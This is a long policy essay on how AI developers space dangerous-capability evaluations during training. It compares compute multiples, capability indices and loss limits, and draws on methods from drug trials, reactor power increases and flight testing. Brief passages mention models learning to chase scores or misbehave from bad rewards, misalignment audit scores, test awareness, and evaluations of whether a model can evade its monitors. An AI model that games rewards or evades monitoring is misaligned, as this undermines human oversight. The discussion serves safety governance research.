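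In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models gained 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. By the earlier conversion, effective compute grew about 8-fold a year before that date and about 60-fold a year after it, so the time needed for a fourfold increase fell from 7.9 months to 4.1. This speedup is very close to the doubling in Anthropic's illustration. A developer who chose a fourfold interval in 2023, expecting each step to last about eight months, would have had to test about twice as often after April 2024. If it had kept testing every eight months, effective compute would have grown about 15-fold between tests.

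Even along the faster trend, the gains between successive record-holders varied widely. OpenAI's o1 scored 6.0 points more than o1-mini, released three months earlier, a gain equivalent to a 4.5-fold rise in computation. o3-pro scored only 0.4 points more than o3, released two months earlier, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.2 points more than GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven weeks earlier. Of these three pairs, only o1-mini and o1 have 90% intervals that do not overlap.

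Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was a larger jump. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks. Its best models had gained about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, equal to roughly five months of progress at the earlier rate. Adding the two months of expected progress makes the whole step from Opus 4.6 about 8 points.

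If Anthropic's points are about equal to Epoch AI's, 8 points correspond to a sevenfold rise in effective compute. With the lowest and highest values of *k* from the LLaMA families, the figure ranges from 5 to 16. A measurement error of 3 points, typical for models at this level on Epoch AI's index, could put it anywhere from 3.5 to 16. The central estimate is larger than any interval that developers had chosen and larger than Anthropic's original sixfold buffer. Staff who tested only finished models would have crossed the whole buffer in a single step.

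Whether the jump began a faster trend is less certain. Anthropic calculated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. This wide range shows how much the result depends on one model. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview by nine days, was 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. Anthropic attributed the advances it could identify to human researchers, not to help from AI, but did not publish the details.

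Public scores can also miss steps that have already happened. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's data include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model at the time.

A developer that waited for progress to speed up before shortening its interval would notice the change late. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data and found that it usually took two to three months to recognise a doubling in the rate of progress. When the rate had not changed, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. At 81-fold growth a fourfold step lasts 3.8 months, so most of the step could be over before the developer knew that it needed a smaller one.

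## Testing by the calendar or by measured capability

A developer that distrusts multiples of effective compute can instead test every few months, or test whenever its models' measured capability has risen by a set amount. Testing by the calendar is simpler, but the amount of progress between tests then depends on how fast research is moving. Testing by measured capability keeps that amount fixed, if the measurement is good enough.

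### From three months to six

Anthropic's first policy required tests at least every three months. In October 2024, the company changed the policy to require tests after six months' worth of post-training enhancements had accumulated. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy gives some evidence for this. The latest round of tests finished three days late, and the company said the delay let staff draw out more of the model's ability. Some tests also left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A rushed round that misses an ability can be as bad as no round, because the next chance to notice it comes a full interval later.

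Three useful days are still weak evidence for adding three months. Anthropic could instead have assigned more staff to each round of tests or allowed a grace period of a few weeks. A longer review in a drug trial also postpones the next dose, whereas Anthropic's longer interval postponed only the tests while work on the models continued.

Models also improve much more in six months than they used to. Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best models gained about 6.8 points on its capability index every six months, equal to roughly a fivefold rise in effective compute. If the pace doubles, they will gain 13.6 points in the same period, equal to about a 30-fold rise.

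Recent scores suggest that the pace has at least doubled. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's unreleased models scored 175.8 in August 2026 and 186.3 in November, a gain of 10.5 points in three months. At the old rate, the gain would have been 3.4 points. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but even with an error of 3 points on each score, the gain would probably exceed 6 points.

The pace can also change at one company and not at another. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suspects that both companies got the same one-off boost from large-scale reasoning training, at different times. If so, a six-month testing rule written for the whole industry in 2024 would have allowed about twice as much progress between tests at OpenAI as at Anthropic,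 and the dates alone would not have revealed the difference.

### Risk Reports and the word "significantly"

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, in force since July, no longer sets a test interval in effective compute. Instead, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes models as they stood on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. It covers all publicly released models, and any internal model whose risks from sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports.

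Under this schedule, outsiders could wait seven months to read about a new model. If Anthropic starts using the model internally the day after a coverage date, the report published 30 days later need not cover it, and the next may come six months after that.

Two provisions for extra analyses are meant to close this gap. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. The 30 days start from that decision, even if staff began using the model earlier.

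Anthropic decides what "significantly" means, and the policy gives no number. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, makes judgement calls on how to interpret it. The chief executive and this officer also approve each Risk Report and have the final say on whether its assessment is adequate. They must then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust need to approve the report only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

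Revisions since February have added some outside checks. Since April, the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic also plans to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, but the third party will not judge whether the company's conclusions were right.

SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes the August 2026 Risk Report, which covers an unreleased system called Model 2 that staff already used heavily. Anthropic called the model a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview. Under the 2024 rule's wording, a reader could at least have asked whether the improvement was equivalent to a fourfold rise in effective compute.

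Anthropic was already having trouble with fixed tests before the rewrite. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5, another capability trigger without a numerical threshold.

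### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

OpenAI dropped its twofold interval in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. It now tests in response to events such as the planned release of a frontier model, an internal agent that substantially extends what the company's systems can do, or an update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. The framework does not define "substantially" numerically. A new way of using an old model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, can also require a fresh assessment.

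Google DeepMind likewise no longer relies on its sixfold figure. The September 2025 version of its framework calls for a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The company still sets alert thresholds for its tests, which are meant to be triggered before a model can reach a dangerous level between rounds of testing. Whether they are triggered in time depends on how far apart the rounds are, which the framework does not specify.

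The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to run light, often automated tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or the model's access to users and tools. They must also update the safety report for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

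The code does not say how far apart the trigger points should be, but it asks each developer to justify them in writing. None of the early company policies gave a written justification for the size of its compute multiple.

### How a capability index works

A capability index could replace "significantly" with a number. Epoch AI and Anthropic both build their indices with item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that it can score a model from any subset of the benchmarks, so no single benchmark has to be run on every model.

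Suppose three imaginary models have taken two benchmarks between them:

| | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | 12% |
| Model Q | 88% | 50% |
| Model R | not taken | 73% |

The calculation goes like this:

1. Assume that scores follow the S-shaped curve of Ho and colleagues, in which a model with capability *C* scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty *D* equals *C*.
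2. Turn each score *s* into a distance between model and benchmark: *C* − *D* = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / *α*. If the steepness *α* is 0.2 per index point, a score of 50% means a distance of 0, 73% means 5 points above the benchmark, 88% means 10 above and 12% means 10 below.
3. Link the distances. Model P is level with the easier benchmark. Model Q is 10 points above it and level with the harder one, and Model R is 5 points above that.
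4. Choose a starting point. If P is 130, then Q is 140 and R is 145.

The result predicts that R would score about 95% on the easier benchmark, on which it has never been tested. With real data, the slope differs between benchmarks and no set of values fits every score exactly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit the scores most closely overall.

### An increment in index points

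A developer could promise a full round of tests whenever a model scores *Δ* points above the last fully assessed model. If its models gain *g* points a year, a round is due every 12*Δ* / *g* months. A fourfold increase in computation typically adds 5.5 points. With a step of that size, tests would be due every 4.9 months at Anthropic's old pace and every 2.4 months at twice that pace, without anyone having to notice the speedup and rewrite the rule.

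An index would also measure progress that a compute multiple misses. For example, OpenAI's gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have counted as four steps.

Measurement error makes it harder to schedule tests by measured capability. If each of two scores is uncertain by 3 points either way and the errors are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 4.2 points. A measured rise of 5.5 points could then reflect a true rise of anywhere from 1.3 to 9.7. A developer who wanted to be fairly sure that the true rise between tests never exceeded 5.5 points would have to test again after a measured rise of only 1.3, which would mean testing nearly every new model. The errors in two models' scores on the same benchmarks may partly cancel, so the uncertainty is probably smaller than this.

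An index score also comes late. Researchers can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, but they can't get a fair score on coding or science benchmarks until the model has been through most of its later training. By then the developer has already taken the step, so judging its size in advance requires a forecast.

The most familiar objection to benchmarks is saturation, which means that once a model answers nearly everything correctly, its score can't measure further progress. In the example above, a rise from 50% to 51% on a benchmark adds 0.2 points to the index, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 3.5. A few errors in the answer key could therefore change a strong model's index score more than a real improvement would.

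Developers can reply that an index can still be used after its original benchmarks become too easy. They can add harder ones, and testing some models on both the old and new benchmarks is enough to keep the scale connected. But the scale is least reliable while the new tests are still too hard for most models, and new benchmarks can also change what the index measures. If the hard new tests are mostly about programming, a point gained at the top of the scale reflects programming ability more than a point gained at the bottom does.

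### Kaplan's case for several measures

Pachocki prefers pretraining loss partly because it avoids saturation. He also argues, as 机器之心 summarises his proposal, that loss may warn of abilities that no existing benchmark tests for, and that researchers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which he thinks some of the danger may arise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal and complained that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests without naming a concrete alternative. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.)

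Kaplan named one four days later, in December 2026. He agrees with Pachocki that developers must not let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, and that they need shared measures for slowing down. He also published Anthropic's own figures, some of which 机器之心 lists:

| Claude model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
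| 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models illustrate the first of Kaplan's three objections to a limit on loss. Scores rose 10.5 index points across the three models while loss stayed the same, because loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

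Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, train partly for an objective other than predicting the next word, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. These changes need not weaken the finished product, and customers do not pay for low loss. Kaplan argues that a company could lower a capability score only by selling a worse product or lying, and that auditors could more easily catch the lie.

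A third way to get a low score is to test half-heartedly. Anthropic's own tests in 2024 left out standard techniques, with no intent to deceive. Kaplan's charts also show how much the setup matters. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models only in their public configuration, so the two sets of scores are hard to compare. An increment defined in index points would need rules on how much effort to put into testing.

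Kaplan's last objection is that a company that could not lower its loss further because of a limit would train smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which he thinks might be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. As evidence, he compares four models that Anthropic post-trained in the same batch. In an automated audit, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

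Kaplan calls this preliminary, and he notes that Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be taking a test. Another weakness is that the comparison varies the strength of the pretrained model, whereas his argument depends on what happens when a company adds more reinforcement learning to a weak one. He also concedes that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor, but he expects the AI systems that monitor them to improve as well.

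Kaplan considers training compute the worst measure of all. He holds that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, so total training compute is now a much worse guide than loss to what a model can do. He thinks a developer under no speed limit might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations to train one model. Compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also use it to run experiments and generate data.

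Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than this, and that using the threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵. In the comments on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov notes that McCandlish's statement covers only "most" of the models, so the largest ones may well have used more than 10²⁶.

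This is a strong argument against spacing tests by raw compute and a weaker one against effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms. But under its 2025 policy, Anthropic already estimated effective compute from how well a model did on relevant tasks. A capability index measures the same thing more directly, because it doesn't convert performance into the compute of a hypothetical training run.

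Kaplan's proposal combines several measures:

- loss, as an early warning
- a capability index, for models that have finished training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved

Independent evaluators working inside each company would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. The proposal also refers to a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive that a company wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research. This is closer to a hold point than any calendar rule in Anthropic's policy, because the wait begins when a new model is finished and blocks its most worrying use while staff test it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legal speed limits on self-improvement. In late November, Anthropic also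 postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

Kaplan does not say how many index points should separate two rounds of tests, or at what score a company should stop.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had answered some of these objections in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, two days before he published. They accept that companies could game a limit on loss and that post-training alone might produce a superhuman AI researcher. They would still adopt the limit, because outside auditors would probably notice flagrant gaming and the industry could add other limits later.

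Larsen and colleagues' main worry also applies to an index. While a limit holds, researchers keep finding better algorithms that the company cannot yet use. When the limit lifts, the company can apply them all at once, and the next step may be far larger than planned. They expect this backlog to be somewhat worse under a cap on general capability than under a cap on loss, because a cap on loss still lets post-training continue. They propose limiting research into better algorithms too.

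### Whether index points are equal steps

Gregory Lewis objects that no scale of ability has equal units, so a 5-point gain from 130 to 135 may not be as much of an improvement as one from 180 to 185.

The imaginary models P, Q and R show how deep the problem goes. On the index, the step from P to Q (10 points) is twice the step from Q to R (5 points). Now replace each capability *C* with a new number:

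*E* = exp(0.1 × (*C* − 130))

P becomes 1.0, Q becomes 2.7 and R becomes 4.5, so the two steps are almost equal. If researchers rewrite the S-shaped curve to match, the new scale predicts every benchmark score as well as the old one. The data determine the models' order and expected scores, but the distances between models depend on the curve shape researchers choose.

One reply is that a trigger depends only on how the scale orders models. The rule "test again when a model passes 185" applies to the same models on either scale, once 185 has been converted. The objection still rules out using a fixed step of 5.5 points indefinitely on the grounds that the steps are equal. A developer would have to justify the step size again at each level, based on what it knows about dangerous abilities at that level.

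Older fields have much the same problem, even though their units are equal. An extra fifty knots adds more load to a wing at high speed than at low speed, and doctors do not assume that every extra milligram does the same harm. Flight testers and doctors space their steps by what they know of the load or the toxicity. AI developers could likewise tie index points to something outside the scale, such as the length of task a model can complete, which grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every 5.5 points. Lewis's objection would then apply to task length, since going from one hour to two may not be the same advance as going from fifty hours to a hundred.

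The choice of scale matters more for rules about speed. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated AI research may have been crossed if aggregate capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate and AI's own contribution plausibly accounts for much of the change. A steady gain of 14 points a year on the usual index shows no acceleration, but on the *E* scale the same models' rate of progress would seem to double every six months.

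A sudden change in the rate of progress depends less on the scale than a gradual speedup, which researchers could remove or create by choosing another scale. If progress doubles in speed from one month to the next, the rates just before and just after the break differ by a factor of two on any smooth version of the scale. The breaks that nostalgebraist describes at OpenAI and Anthropic are of this kind, if they were as abrupt as they look.

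## Setting an interval for AI training with each field's method

AI developers have not published a calculation behind any of their testing intervals, but they could borrow a method from one of the older fields. The table compares the four fields.

| | Cancer drug trials | Reactor power | Flight testing | AI training (2023–24 policies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity stepped | Dose | Heat output | Airspeed, dynamic pressure and Mach number | Effective compute |
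| Usual increment | 100% at first, shrinking to 33%; or 40% throughout | 25% of rated power in new plants; 1–4% in uprates | No standard; about 27 knots in one NASA test | 2, 4 or 6 times |
| Stated reason for its size | Slow down near the expected limit; 40% is about as finely as doctors can estimate a dose | None for 25% or 3.5% | Distance to the predicted flutter speed, and trust in the prediction | None for the multiple itself |
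| Evidence at the hold | Side effects in one to six patients | Tests compared with predictions; stress limits | Damping and frequencies, projected to the next speed | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| Possible retreat | Lower dose for the next patients | Lower power | Slow down, if there is time | Pause training; lock down or delete the weights |

Only flight testers routinely base the size of each step on how far away the danger seems to be. The other fields' methods can still help an AI developer, because doctors have rules for reacting to early signs of harm, and the owners of uprated reactors decide in advance which results will make them turn back.

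### Three schedules for one climb

Suppose a developer sets its current model's effective compute at 1 and thinks that a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, lies at about 100. The developer could quadruple effective compute at each step, double it at each step, or take steps that shrink as it approaches 100. The table shows the results of each schedule if the estimate is right and if the threshold is actually at 20.

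| Schedule | Levels tested | Threshold at 100: assessments | Overshoot | Threshold at 20: assessments | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 4, 16, 64, 256 | 4 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Doubling | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 | 7 | 1.3 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Shrinking | 4, 16, 32, 64, 90, 125 | 6 | 1.25 | 3 | 1.6 |

If the threshold is at 100, shrinking steps overshoot slightly less than doublings and need one fewer assessment. They also do well with a threshold at 20, but partly by luck, because the large early steps happen to end at 16. With a threshold at 5, the shrinking schedule would go from 4 to 16, which is 3.2 times the threshold, while doublings would stop at 8.

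An estimate that is too low wastes time instead. If the threshold is at 300 and staff continue in steps of 1.4 after 125, they need nine assessments to reach it, compared with five on the fourfold schedule. Doctors who use the modified Fibonacci scheme have the same problem with a drug like doxorubicin.

These figures assume the tests work. If staff miss the danger at the first level above 100, they next reach 1,024 on the fourfold schedule, about ten times the threshold. They reach 256 with doublings and about 175 with shrinking steps. Small steps near the threshold therefore give staff a second chance to notice the danger before they overshoot very far.

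However, they give staff little new information. By the conversion based on Ho and colleagues' data, a step of 1.4 adds only about 1.4 points to the capability index, less than half of a typical measurement error. The results at 90 may look just like those at 64, and staff should not take that as a sign that the threshold is far away.

### What the extra assessments cost

Effective compute grows 26-fold a year, as estimated from Ho and colleagues' data, so a hundredfold rise takes about 17 months. If development waits for each round of tests, and each round takes about a month, which is Anthropic's target, testing adds four months under the fourfold schedule, six under the shrinking schedule and seven under the doubling schedule.

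A developer can avoid the delay by continuing to scale up during the tests, but effective compute then grows by another factor of 1.3 in a month. A fourfold step becomes 5.2-fold, and a 1.4-fold step becomes 1.8-fold. If progress is twice as fast, the monthly factor is 1.7 and the 1.4-fold step becomes 2.4-fold. The last two steps of the shrinking schedule would also take less than three weeks each, so staff would still be testing one model when the next was due. Very small steps are useful only if development stops at each one, as a reactor's power increase stops at each hold point.

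A developer could run automated tests often and save full assessments for hold points, much as the crew at Susquehanna took readings between its formal reviews. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly let staff begin with a test as simple as multiple choice and do a thorough assessment only if the model scored well.

The more intensive tests can be very slow. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes simulations in which novices attempt a series of steps from an attack, some with the model's help and some without. Researchers then measure how much the help raises the novices' success rate. Anthropic expected testing a more dangerous model before release to take experts at least many dozens of hours for each type of misuse.

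Waiting also adds to the backlog of unused algorithms that worries Larsen and colleagues, a problem that a reactor crew holding at 50% power doesn't face. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, six months of waiting would add an unused gain of about 2.4 times. If the developer then used 1.4 times as much raw computation, the real step would be about 3.4 times.

Even so, Larsen and colleagues argue that the backlog of unused algorithms makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that developers could lift the limit gradually. To lift it gradually, a developer would have to include the backlog when calculating the next step.

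### An imaginary test of hacking

In the three schedules, the developer uses each assessment only to check whether the model has passed the threshold. The older fields draw more information from their results. To see how much difference this makes, suppose the developer tests for hacking with 200 tasks and sets the threshold at success on half of them, and the current model succeeds on 2%.

Staff assume that the score *s* follows an S-shaped curve like the one Ho and colleagues used for benchmarks. In terms of effective compute *F*, the curve is:

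ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a* + *b* ln *F*

The current score fixes *a* at −3.89. The value of *b*, which determines how quickly the score rises, is a guess. Staff think it is 0.85, which puts the threshold at 100, but if it is 1.30, the threshold is 20.

| Effective compute | Score staff expect (threshold at 100) | Score if the threshold is at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 6% | 11% |
| 16 | 18% | 43% |
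| 32 | 28% | 65% |
| 64 | 41% | 82% |

### The drug rule: shrink the steps at the first warning

The developer could copy accelerated titration by taking fourfold steps until the model succeeds at 20% of the tasks, then 1.4-fold steps.

Staff don't need to know in advance where the threshold is. If it is at 100, they test at 4 and 16 without a warning, get one at 64, and continue to 90 and 125. They overshoot by a factor of 1.25, as in the shrinking schedule, but with five assessments instead of six. If the threshold is at 20, the warning comes at 16 and the next step ends at 22, overshooting by a factor of 1.1.

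The rule works only if the warning comes early enough. With the threshold at 100, the score reaches 20% at an effective compute of about 19, so compute can still grow about fivefold before crossing the threshold. If the threshold is 20, the score reaches 20% at about 7, leaving room for less than threefold growth. A fourfold step from 6 to 24 would then carry the model past the threshold without any warning beforehand. Some of the drug trials that Simon and colleagues modelled had the same weakness.

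A developer therefore needs to know how much effective compute separates the warning sign from the dangerous ability. It could estimate this by giving the same tasks to a series of models of different sizes and scoring partial success. Developers already have such models, but in 2024 Anthropic could not say with confidence how large its safety buffer was. Until a developer can estimate its buffer with confidence, it should keep the early steps well below a fourfold increase in effective compute or choose a much weaker sign as the warning.

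### The uprate rule: declare the limits and go back if a result exceeds them

A developer could declare limits on test scores in advance, as the owner of Susquehanna did for vibration. For the hacking test, it would write down a limit for each level before training. At level 4, where staff expect a score of 6%, they might set the limit at 9%, or 18 tasks.

The model has about a 4% chance of exceeding that limit by luck if the threshold is at 100, and about a 78% chance of exceeding it if the threshold is at 20. If the threshold is at 20 and the model stays within the limit, it would score about 43% at level 16 instead of the expected 18%, a difference far too large to be luck. Staff would then stop at 16, below the threshold. A developer who took the same fourfold steps but checked only for a score of 50% would have gone on to 64.

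In this example, comparing results with predictions improves safety more than switching from fourfold steps to doublings. It also adds little work, because staff are already running the tests.

Going back is technically easy too, because developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one that passed. As at Susquehanna, they would then have to explain the surprise before trying again.

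The rule requires a developer to make a forecast for every dangerous ability before each training run. Anthropic promised such forecasts in 2023, including the chance that a model would reach the next safety level. But it said the forecasts were not hard commitments and would only inform people such as executives and the board. A developer that already makes forecasts could turn them into limits with little extra work.

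Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company had kept to its limits. Anthropic said that its redactions to METR's assessment aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". As a partial solution, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, as some bank supervisors have. By November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. They could record the limits before a training run and compare them with the results without publishing either.

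Pachocki's proposal for common limits on pretraining loss resembles the uprate rule, except that the limits would apply to several companies. Larsen and colleagues think a concrete measure like loss would be harder for a company to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They also want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, and note that Pachocki did not name one.

A common limit would also need a common test. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's reply, explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the loss values. Larsen and colleagues expect that a third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily.

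Deciding what would justify continuing is harder. Engineers at Susquehanna could measure the stress in the steel and compare it with a known fatigue limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post about the proposal, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming AI development after a limit is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. He would rather cap compute or delay the use of new models. Davidmanheim thinks developers should stop all training until they have agreed on rules.

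### The flight rule: go no further than the last results allow

Flight engineers extend the trend in damping or the flutter margin to decide how far the pilot may go next. In the hacking example, staff have two scores after the first step, 2% at level 1 and 11% at level 4. These give a value for *b*:

*b* = (−2.09 + 3.89) / ln 4 = 1.30

The score reaches 50% when the left side of the formula is zero, so the predicted threshold is exp(3.89 / 1.30), or about 20. After one step, staff know that their estimate of 100 was probably far too high.

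However, the prediction is as fragile as a flutter prediction based on three frequencies. The first model's score of 2% represents four successful tasks. With two successes, the predicted threshold would be 13, and with six it would be 32. A cautious developer would plan for the lowest figure and keep some margin, perhaps by going only to 10. That is a step of 2.5 instead of 4, and the result at 10 would improve the next prediction.

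Developers can make some forecasts of this kind. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecast AI agents' scores on tests of programming, hacking and AI research. It used release dates to predict models' general ratings, and those ratings to predict their test scores. It also made separate forecasts for agents with better tools and prompts, which matter because they can raise scores without a larger training run. But a developer cannot use a forecast based on release dates to predict the effect of doubling the size of its next training run. To do that, the developer would have to replace the date with effective compute or another measure of the planned step.

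Loss alone would be a poor substitute for measuring abilities directly. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If so, developers can currently apply the flight rule only to abilities they have already measured in several models, and a new ability could appear within a single step, as flutter can appear suddenly in flight.

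### Comparisons other authors have made

Writers on AI policy have compared AI with drugs, reactors and aircraft for years, but often to decide who must prove that a system is safe, or when. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) compares a licence to release an AI model with the approval a drug needs before sale. It adds that checks before release may come too late, because models can be stolen and because companies already use them internally and try them out on a small scale before a wide release.

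*Taking control* (2023) uses nuclear safety to criticise scaling policies like Anthropic's. Under these policies, it argues, a developer may keep scaling until tests find a danger, whereas the owner of a proposed reactor must show in advance that the risk is acceptable. It cites a 1986 limit of 0.1% on the increase in cancer rates near a plant. It calls for governments to ban development above some level of computing power unless the developer has positive evidence of safety.

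The criticism is fair for a developer who continues until a test fails. It applies less to one who follows the uprate or flight rule, because that developer must justify each step with a positive prediction. But even a good prediction that a hacking score will stay below 50% would not show that the model is safe in other ways.

*Certified Safe* (2024) compares the effort involved in testing. Clinical trials can take as long as a decade in total, and certifying a new type of aircraft requires thousands of flight hours. A month of tests for each AI model is very short by comparison. But a decade of trials covers much more than dose escalation, so the comparison does not show that every step in AI training needs years of testing. *Certified Safe* also says the question for AI is how reliably developers can create and carry out evaluation, safety and security measures.

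*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closer to staged testing. It proposes an AI project run by the United States and its allies and modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, which built a series of larger and more expensive particle accelerators. The partners would decide separately on each new computing cluster and each large training run, so they could build trust before committing more money. The expected interval between decisions to move to the next stage is one to two years. If the project's effective compute grew 26-fold a year, each decision would cover an increase of at least 26 times. Stages of that size may suit budgeting, but they are far too large to use as safety increments.

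Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* makes the broadest comparison. Microsoft gathered independent experts from eight fields, including civil aviation, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, and used their case studies to draw lessons for AI and advise policymakers on testing and governance.

### Where the methods may not carry over

All three older fields have a definition of harm. Doctors agree on what a dose-limiting toxicity is, engineers know the fatigue limit of steel, and an aircraft flutters when damping falls below zero. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, AI lacks anything like the hazard categories for nuclear facilities, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on those for biological laboratories, but conceded that the highest laboratory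 levels cover germs that already exist, while its own would cover systems that nobody had built.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to emerge when OpenAI's loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them yet.

AI training has no agreed limit, so developers cannot use steps of a quarter of the maximum, as operators do with a new reactor. The missing limit matters less for the drug rule, because doctors also begin without knowing the maximum tolerated dose. They need only a definition of unacceptable harm and a sign that it is getting close.

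Government agencies could supply that definition. Under the 2026 proposal, they would test AI hazard levels against real incidents and publish the levels within six months. Anderson-Samways and colleagues, who want to borrow risk limits from other industries, tentatively suggest setting the risk threshold for one safety level at a hundredth of the threshold for the next. This would create a buffer measured in risk, but developers would still have to work out how much risk a given test score implies.

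Even with a clear limit, developers may discover an ability only after testing ends. If another technique matched the ninefold gain from step-by-step prompting, a model that passed at level 16 could perform like one at level 144, past the threshold, without any new training. A forum post about the 2024 release of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that if outside evaluators see only a limited version of a model, users with more time and later techniques may find dangerous abilities that the evaluators missed.

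The closest parallel is a drug whose side effects appear late. Doctors testing such a drug review earlier patients again before each dose increase, and a developer could likewise retest its older models whenever a powerful new technique appears. Under Anthropic's first policy, if a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Retesting cannot prevent a surprise, so the developer also needs a margin at least as large as the gains it expects from new techniques.

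Good tests may become scarce. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* observes that developers justify releasing models partly by citing upper limits on the models' risk, and suggests testing models on unsolved problems as one way to keep measuring them. The funder Open Philanthropy has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to fill the role people expect of them. Under any of the three rules, a developer that can no longer measure the danger no longer has a reason to take another step of any size.

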